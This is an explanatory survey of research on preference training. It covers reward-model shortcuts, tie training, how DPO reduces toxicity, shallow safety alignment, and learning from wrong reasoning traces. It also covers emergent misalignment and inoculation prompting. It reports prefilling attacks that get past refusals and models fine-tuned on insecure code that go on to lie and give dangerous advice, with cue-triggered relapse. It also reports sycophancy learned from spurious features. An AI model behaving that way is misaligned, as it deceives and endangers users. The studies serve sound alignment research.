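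A closer test used 424 sentences from research papers. Four reward models scored each sentence as written, with its "rather than" clause deleted, and with that clause replaced by one of equal length that drew no contrast. All four gave the original the highest average score. One model scored the original 1.54 points above the shortened sentence and the version with the replacement clause 0.91 points above it, so most of that model's preference was for more text. The rest could come from the contrast or from the original clause's specific content.

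There is no direct evidence that preference training creates the habit of using phrases such as "rather than". Zamaraeva and colleagues had versions of Tülu 3 8B write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For the 2026 papers, the model used "rather than" 0.44 times per 1,000 words after SFT and 0.22 after DPO. But Tülu 3's preference pairs barely favour the phrase, so a large rise would have been surprising. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol used it about twice per 1,000 words, but its training data is private.

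The researchers suspect that judging answers one pair at a time is part of the problem. A contrast can look careful in a single short answer but become tiresome by its eighth use in a paper, and a label on one short answer can't reflect that. Suppressing one phrase may also just lead the model to use a similar one more often. When GPT-6-sol revised its versions of the 2026 papers, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94.

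### Recognising who wrote the answer

If one source writes the good examples and another writes the bad ones, a model can learn to recognise the source. This is how a student learned to use emojis from pairs that always favoured Gemma's answers. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked this process during training for a different task, search. They trained models to score relevant documents above irrelevant ones. Some of the irrelevant documents were real texts that resembled a good match, and others were written by a language model asked for convincing near misses.

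The table shows how well the trained models ranked documents on two of the four tests, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Irrelevant documents used in training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 77.2 | 55.9 |
| Machine-written | 0.02 | 6.8 |
| Both | 74.3 | 55.4 |
| Both, with the researchers' corrections | 78.2 | 57.2 |

Training on machine-written negatives alone worked very badly. Many of the negatives were meant to be near misses but were too vague or off topic. Even the better ones had a recognisable style, which the model could use to reject them without considering the query.

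In the mixed training, each machine-written document at first had about as much weight in the loss as a real one. By the end it had less than 1% as much, because the model had learned to spot it. These documents still changed the model, but increasingly in ways that had to do with their origin. Their gradients grew to 1.4 times the size of those from real documents and aligned less and less with the direction that separates relevant from irrelevant text.

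The researchers address this in two ways. First, they have a language model list what makes a document answer the query, then rewrite the document so that it fails one of those requirements, just as the pen near miss changes only the price. Second, they add a term to the loss that spreads the scores of machine-written documents over the same range as those of real ones, which makes it harder to tell from a score whether a machine wrote the document. Training with both changes scores 1 to 3 points higher than training on real documents alone on all four tests.

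Ranking documents differs from writing answers, but preference training can allow the same shortcut. He and colleagues suspected this when their student model learned badly from pairs whose chosen and rejected answers came from separate sources.

### Training the reward model to ignore listed features

Length terms deal with one feature at a time. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a loss for reward models, called PRISM, that covers several at once:

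L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − λ₁ × K) + λ₂ × R

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. K measures how alike the two answers are in a list of surface features, such as length and tone. K is 1 if the features match and close to 0 if they are far apart. R measures how strongly the scores correlate with each feature across a batch of answers. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two corrections.

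Subtracting K gives more weight in training to pairs whose surface features match. If λ₁ is 0.5 and the model gives both answers the same score, a pair with matching features gets a weight of σ(0.5) = 0.62, while a pair with very different features gets about 0.50. R penalizes scores that rise with length or any other listed feature.

Ye and colleagues report that PRISM made reward models more accurate on kinds of preference data they had not trained on, and that language models trained with those rewards relied less on shortcuts. The developer still has to name each feature and find a way to measure it, so PRISM would not have detected "rather than" before someone noticed it.

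### How a tie removes the reward for flattery

Moya and colleagues' remedy, tie training, can work on features that nobody has listed. A developer collects pairs of equally good answers that differ in surface features, randomly labels one answer in each pair as chosen, and adds these pairs to the ordinary ones. The loss function stays the same.

In the pens example, a tie could pair "Great question! 12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £2 = £8" with the same answer without the compliment. Suppose earlier training has given the flattering version a margin of 0.7 over the plain one. The loss is 0.403 if the random label marks the flattering version as better, and 1.103 if it marks the plain one. The average is 0.753, and the model can lower it to 0.693 only by reducing the margin to zero.

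The opposite labels don't cancel. A label in favour of flattery pushes its weight up with strength σ(−0.7) = 0.33, while a label against it pushes the weight down with strength σ(0.7) = 0.67, so each tie pushes the weight down by 0.17 on average. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, written by the method's developers, explains that a preference for a spurious feature loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. Both answers have the correct price, so the tie doesn't directly change the weight of the price.

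Adding 500 such ties to the 1,000 pen pairs changes only the 1.00 in the second line of the equations, which becomes 1.50. The weight on the compliment falls from 0.33 to 0.16, and the weight on the price rises from 0.74 to 0.87. With 1,000 ties, the weights are 0.11 and 0.91. The weight on the price rises because it now has to fit labels that the weight on the compliment used to fit.

To test the method on a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels. Price, location and star rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the building's age and the number of employees, correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel when that correlation stayed the same, disappeared or reversed.

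| Training data | Same | None | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained on ties also had more data, but that probably doesn't explain the gain. In a separate test on a small neural network, accuracy when the correlation was reversed stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of a large training set, accuracy reached about 70%.

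In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues asked which ties help most. A tie pushes the model with an average strength of ½ × tanh(m/2), where m is the margin between its two answers. This is 0.17 at a margin of 0.7 and zero if the model is indifferent. They therefore chose the ties on which the model had the strongest preference. In one experiment, the chosen answer was always the safer one and usually contained more emojis. When the unsafe answer later had more emojis, a model trained with 500 selected ties picked the safe one 68.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a model trained with 500 random ties. On the hotels, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

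In these tests, the researchers planted the spurious features and made the ties by editing them. In ordinary use, someone has to decide whether two essays or two pieces of advice are equally good. A judge who favors bold text will rate a slightly worse answer that uses it as equal to a better one, and training on that tie can't correct the judge's bias. The developers concede this, but point out that ties approved by a careful judge can still reduce a model's reliance on features that would fool only a careless judge.

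The labels must be random because a judge that picks a winner in each near tie will tend to choose the answer with the more attractive surface, and the pairs will then strengthen the habit they were meant to weaken. Tied pairs can also hurt performance. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding them to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. Two versions of the loss that treat a tie as a separate outcome avoided this damage.

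### How deep do the changes go?

A model's behaviour can also improve while the underlying tendency remains. Lee, Bai and colleagues looked for this inside GPT-2 medium, a small, early language model, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and its average toxicity score on prompts designed to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

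Each layer of such a model stores many vectors, each with a "key". When the model's internal state matches a key, the layer adds the corresponding vector to the state, which makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues identified vectors that promoted insults and obscenities. DPO barely changed these vectors or their keys. It made small changes across the model that shifted its internal state so that it matched the toxic keys less often. The model could still produce toxic text, and did so when the researchers reactivated the vectors.

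Later work revised part of this explanation. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) describes an experiment on several models that lowered the toxic vectors' activity to its post-DPO level and changed nothing else. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect must come from other parts of the network. The change is therefore broader than Lee and colleagues thought, but the experiment doesn't show that DPO erased anything.

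Changes can also be shallow in the sense that they mainly affect the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training had mostly affected the first few tokens of Llama 2 and Gemma models' answers. An opening such as "I cannot" makes the rest of a refusal likely, so training can produce refusals without changing much of what follows. But if an attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer, the model may continue it. These models had been through several kinds of training, so preference pairs may not be the only cause.

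The order of training seems to affect how far into an answer the change reaches. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The models trained in stages were also better at resisting attacks that supply the opening words. Standard DPO still had some effect beyond the opening.

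A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent the harm in its internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes interrupting an answer partway through with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then reading the model's internal state at that marker. The signal that the text was harmful grew clearer there as the answer got longer, though it was much weaker at the answer's ordinary words.

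## Can bad answers be used without a better partner?

A developer often has a bad answer and nothing better to pair it with. If the only answer is the near miss "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £3 = £12", the developer could penalise it, or train the model to imitate it in the hope that its sound steps outweigh the mistake. The developer could also train the model to imitate it with a label that marks it as bad.

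### Training on penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues tested penalties for wrong answers separately from rewards for right ones. Their models made eight attempts at each of 7,500 training problems from MATH. One version of each model trained only on its right attempts, and another trained only on its wrong ones, a method the researchers call negative sample reinforcement. The researchers then gave the models up to 256 attempts at each test problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved.

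| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On a single attempt, a model trained only with penalties for wrong answers, and no reward for right ones, did almost as well as one trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). With four or more attempts, a model trained only on right attempts did worse on MATH than it had before this training. These gaps are reliable because the MATH test has 5,000 problems. AIME has only 30, so its gaps are less reliable. In its last column, the model solved 16 problems after training on wrong attempts and 13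 after training on right ones.

Rewarding one right answer takes probability from other right answers that the model hasn't given, whereas penalising a wrong answer leaves several plausible answers available. These penalties also become rarer as the mistake becomes less likely, because training penalises only the answers that the model gives. A mistake with a probability of 1% comes up about once in 100 attempts. But in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a rejected answer from a fixed dataset comes up on every pass, however improbable it has become.

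The experiment with a second model, Qwen3-4B, suggests that penalties bring out abilities a model already has. With its reasoning mode on, this model solved 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt. After Zhu and colleagues switched that mode off and trained the model on penalties, it solved 94.0%. Training on right attempts alone brought no improvement.

### Where penalties alone fall short

Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy declines after hundreds of updates on wrong attempts alone, but not when training also includes right attempts at a tenth of their usual weight. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics before this training.

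Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried the method on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. With 32 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model trained on penalties alone roughly matched one trained with a variant of GRPO. Training on only right or only wrong attempts damaged the reasoning of a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress on penalties alone and eventually produced garbled text, because training kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones came up. When trained on right attempts alone, the same model learned to guess answers without working them out. Of the weightings tested on the Qwen2.5 model, giving right attempts half the weight of wrong ones worked best.

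Penalties also do little to correct a model's confident mistakes, because the push on a token shrinks as its probability approaches 1. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it protects ordinary grammar and phrasing that appear in wrong answers. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) treats it as a weakness, because confident errors on problems that a model never solves supply almost no gradient, and a method that weights all wrong attempts equally wastes effort on them.

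Outside mathematics, a model may avoid bad answers without giving good ones. *EAPO* (2026) compares the two halves of the method, training on good answers and training on bad ones, using Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions. An AI judge gave the first model 0.783 and the second 0.544. The second model did better on two automatic measures, overlap with a reference text and relevance, but a relevant answer can still be imprecise.

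### Single answers in preference training

Two relatives of DPO also work without pairs. Let r be β times the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is DPO with the chosen answer taken out:

L_NPO = −log σ(−r)

The full version multiplies this loss by a constant. If β is 0.1 and the near miss's log-probability falls from −19 to −24, r is −0.5 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474. The strength of the push on the log-probability is σ(r), which drops from 0.50 to 0.38. Developers use NPO to make a model forget particular text, and the weakening push helps prevent the collapse that can follow if training simply drives the log-probability down.

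Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a verdict of good or bad on each answer:

L_good = 1 − σ(r − z)

L_bad = 1 − σ(z − r)

The reference point z measures how far the model has drifted overall from the reference model. The loss falls as a bad answer's score drops below z or a good answer's score rises above it. Training has the strongest effect when the score is near z and a weaker one further away in either direction, so KTO has little effect on a bad answer that it has already suppressed, or on one that still scores far above z despite training. Developers can weight the losses for good and bad answers differently. KTO's name refers to Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

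### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that such methods work because of a basic difference between knowing what is wrong and knowing what is better. The argument, which comes without new experiments, runs as follows:

1. A judge who picks the better of two answers weighs accuracy, tone, detail and much else. The right amount of each depends on the others and on who is asking, so no number of labels can fully specify it.
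2. A model trained on such labels picks up simpler features that go along with approval, such as agreeing with the user.
3. Faults are separate from one another, finite in kind and possible to check one at a time, and a fault in one context is a fault in all.
4. Each prohibition permanently rules out some answers. With enough of them, any answer that remains is roughly acceptable.

Cheng also appeals to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample refutes a universal claim that no number of confirming cases can prove.

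There is good evidence for the second step, including the rise in sycophancy after Olmo 3's preference training. The third step is much weaker. A multiplication problem has one right answer and infinitely many wrong ones. If the right total is £8, ruling out £12 still leaves £13, £14 and so on, and the only short rule that excludes every wrong total is "the total is £8", which describes the right answer. Zhu and colleagues' marking program compared each attempt with an answer key, so its penalties also depended on knowing the right answers.

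Faults can also depend on context or on one another. Whether a reply leaks private information depends on whose information it is and who asked. A rule against giving medical advice can clash with a rule against leaving out a serious risk.

Which kind of example is enough depends on the rules that the learner has to choose between, so Popper's asymmetry doesn't settle the matter. In the example of the shop that accepts only small orders, refused orders alone would reveal the limit, because the smallest one shows where it lies. If the shop instead refused small orders and accepted larger ones, accepted orders alone would reveal the limit.

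The fourth step fails because a blank reply contains no malware, invented citations, private data or false statements, so adding more prohibitions of this kind will never exclude it. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive training, and would reserve prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. The EAPO result fits that concession. Even for safety, though, penalising an answer doesn't determine what replaces it, as shown by the models that became more compliant after training on pairs of refusals.

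Some of Cheng's supporting cases use good answers as well as bad ones. KTO trains on both, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model revise its own answers to fit written principles, produces revisions that serve as positive examples. Cheng also predicts that models with more negative knowledge will give shorter, denser answers. Tang and colleagues found that penalties made answers longer and rewards made them shorter, but this isn't a direct test because Cheng's prediction compares models of different ability.

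Penalising a bad answer may be enough, without showing the model a better one, if a checker can recognise the fault and the model already gives a good alternative a reasonable probability.

### Imitating wrong answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a wrong answer makes its mistake more likely, but a long reasoning trace with one mistake can also contain hundreds of sound steps. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems and sorted its traces by whether the final answer matched the answer key. They then trained student models on either about 3,600 traces with right answers or about 3,600 with wrong answers. In the table, "general" is the average score on MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks.

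| Student | Maths, right traces | Maths, wrong traces | General, before training | General, right traces | General, wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

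Neither kind of trace was consistently better for mathematics. On the general tests, which were outside the training domain, students trained on wrong traces scored about 10 to 15 points higher than those trained on correct ones in every comparison. When students were instead trained on MMLU questions and tested on mathematics, wrong traces gave the three smallest students a 3 to 4 point advantage but gave the two largest none.

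Tian and colleagues attribute the effect to variety. They argue that correct traces resemble one another, while wrong ones fail in many different ways, so a student model can't fit them with a few shortcuts. Models trained on wrong traces also made less certain next-token predictions while reasoning, and wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often.

### How many of the wrong traces were wrong?

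To show this variety, Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the 3,660 wrong mathematics traces by type of error. It put 2,599 of them, or 71%, under "Evaluation System". Gemini's instructions, printed in the appendix, divide that category into incorrect answer keys and failures to read a correct answer. If Gemini was right, most of the "wrong" mathematics traces had reached the right answer, and only 1,061 contained an error of their own. The same category made up 23% of the MMLU traces.

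Gemini may have marked the answer key wrong too readily when a trace contained a good argument for a different answer, and only a check by hand could show how often. Some of the traces are certainly wrong. In one, the model misreads a graph's scale, taking each line as 40 miles when it is 20, and then correctly works out a speed of 64 miles per hour from the doubled distance. Like the pen near miss, it has one bad number in otherwise sound working. But a set in which seven out of ten items may have no fault is poor evidence that varied faults help.

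Mislabelled traces could explain why training on the "wrong" set did so little harm to performance in mathematics. They don't explain why that set did better outside mathematics, so the two sets must have differed in some other way. Tian and colleagues balanced the number of traces but don't describe matching the problems across the two sets, and wrong traces tend to come from harder problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that keeping only correct traces removes many long, exploratory traces on difficult problems. Tian and colleagues dropped every trace above 8,192 tokens, which limits how much of the result length could explain, but difficulty could still have played a part.

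Answer format is another possible explanation. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.5% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. The model must have been failing to answer in a form the test accepts. A training set full of answers that a marking program couldn't read probably contains more varied formats, which might help a student model on multiple-choice tests.

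A later experiment makes the large advantage look unusual. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, sampled 16 traces for each of 3,000 problems and trained students on the 22,222 right ones or the 25,778 wrong ones. One of their students, Qwen2.5-7B, also appears in Tian and colleagues' study, and both teams tested it on MMLU-Pro:

| Study | Before training | Right traces | Wrong traces |
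|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 26.6 | 32.7 | 53.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | 38.2 | 50.6 | 48.7 |

The models trained on wrong traces did about equally well across the studies, but the model trained on right traces did surprisingly badly in the first study. The teams tested their models differently, as the scores before training show, but the comparison suggests a problem with the right traces in the first study, or with how the model trained on them answered.

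### What imitation of wrong traces can achieve

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, student models trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of those trained on right ones. On general knowledge, science and coding, the average difference with the ordinary SFT loss ranged from 1.6 points in favour of wrong traces to 0.9 points against. The students improved even on the problems whose wrong solutions they had studied. On these problems, Qwen3-4B-Base went from about 13% to 34.6% after training on wrong traces, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones, so it can't have been memorising the wrong answers.

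Right traces have a clearer lead when both sets cover the same problems. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces of each kind. Right traces gave 52.8% on AIME 2024 and 39.4% on AIME 2025, while wrong ones gave 41.7% and 34.0%. The paper puts the gap at 5–10%, but these scores differ by about 11 and 5 points. Both kinds did far better than the ordinary chat version of the model, which had no such training and scored 10.0% and 13.3%. This doesn't conflict much with the results of Tian and colleagues, whose 14B student also did worse at mathematics after training on wrong traces. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports a smaller gap, 53.5% against 50.3%, for a 14B student of a weaker 7B teacher.

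Models seem to learn from the sound steps in wrong solutions. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained Gemma-2-2B on solutions to MATH problems. Its best accuracy was 23% with a larger model's right solutions, 19% with the larger model's wrong ones, and 17% with right solutions written by people. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text written by a similar model. They then asked the larger model for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Training on those alone gave 8% accuracy, below the 12% Gemma scored before training.

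They also read ten right and ten wrong solutions from the larger model. Six of the wrong solutions had only minor problems, while four of the right ones were fundamentally flawed. One of those four reached the correct total of 9 by counting the same cases more than once. So whether the final answer is right is only a rough guide to the quality of the working that SFT will copy. Exactness still matters in some tasks, such as Countdown, a puzzle that requires hitting a target number exactly. There, Gemma-2-2B reached 36% when trained on right solutions and 16% when trained on wrong ones.

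Wrong traces are most useful when right ones are scarce. With only 512 right traces, Yu and colleagues raised a small student model's average mathematics score from 20.4% to 26.4% by adding five wrong traces for each right one. The benefit shrank as the number of right traces grew. Adding traces also increased the number of training updates, which may account for part of the gain.

Tian and colleagues' own method, gain-based loss weighting (GLOW), avoids the sorting altogether. It trains on every trace and gives each one a weight that depends on how much its loss fell since the previous pass through the data:

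w = α × [1 − σ(β × fall in loss)]

Here α and β are constants set by the developer, and β is unrelated to the β in DPO. With α = 1 and β = 12, a trace whose loss hasn't changed gets a weight of 0.50, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23. Training therefore concentrates on traces that the model is slow to learn. Compared with ordinary SFT on the same mixture, GLOW raised Qwen2.5-7B's general average from 65.6 to 67.3 and its mathematics average from 52.7 to 55.2. The weights don't use the answer key, so errors in the key can't distort them. But a trace that makes no sense may also be slow to learn, and would then get a high weight.

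### Marking bad text as bad

A label lets a model learn from a bad answer without treating it as an example to follow. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues applied this idea to pretraining. They automatically scored pieces of text, for toxicity among other things, and put a tag in front of each piece marking it as good or bad. The model learned to produce each kind of text after its tag. To get good text from the trained model, the developer supplies the good tag.

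In the pens example, training would raise the probability of "4 × £2 = £8" after the good tag and of "4 × £3 = £12" after the bad one. The tags serve a similar purpose to the two heads in Hamdan and Yuret's Likra, but within a single model that can also write answers. Yang and colleagues describe earlier fine-tuning work that used the same method, with a prefix marking whether an attempt succeeded.

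A model trained to imitate bad answers that aren't labeled as bad can learn more than the mistakes in them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. When the requests in the training data said that the insecure code was for educational purposes, the researchers found no such effect in their original tests.

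One interpretation is that training on unexplained bad behaviour shifts the model towards a general character who behaves badly, and that an innocent reason in the prompt removes the need for the shift. Arithmetic errors are less sinister than insecure code, but they might also cause this shift, since *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an effect of harmful or incorrect data. The studies of wrong mathematics traces measured accuracy, so they would have missed a change of character. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) tested fairness and found that Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse after training on incorrect reading-comprehension traces than after training on correct ones.

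### Inoculation, and how it wears off

Inoculation prompting turns the label into an instruction. During training, the prompt requests or describes the bad behaviour, and the developer removes that prompt before using the model. For insecure code, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) gives the example "you write insecure code but otherwise are a helpful, harmless model".

The prompt has to mention the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) compares four prompts for insecure code. A general description of bad behaviour and a specific mention of insecure code both prevented broad misalignment. An irrelevant phrase didn't, and neither did a prompt that closely resembled the specific one but left out the behaviour. A possible explanation is that SFT makes the largest updates on improbable tokens, so if the prompt has already made insecure code likely, training changes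 the model's general behaviour less.

Inoculation leaves the bad behaviour in the model, where a prompt that resembles the training data can trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt itself brought misalignment back, as did harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. Cues also brought back the misalignment that the educational requests had seemed to prevent. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that prompts have the strongest effect when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces.

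Diluting bad examples with good ones has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, at most 2.1% of answers were misaligned. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, models trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user felt bored on a fishing trip. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code didn't remove the effect of code-related cues either.

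These methods still reduce the harm. Less of it remains after inoculation when the model itself wrote the training answers or when the answers include reasoning. Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models. A developer who relies on it needs to test the model with prompts that resemble the bad data, since ordinary tests may miss the remaining harm.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a label that no user would type, an invented token that stands for a kind of quarantine. After fine-tuning on risky advice, ordinary phrases such as "in quarantine mode" still raised misalignment, even without the token. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* describes a further round of training that restores the inoculation prompt and teaches the model to answer as it does without the prompt. This training targets a trigger the developer already knows,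 but few people would have thought to try the fishing trip.
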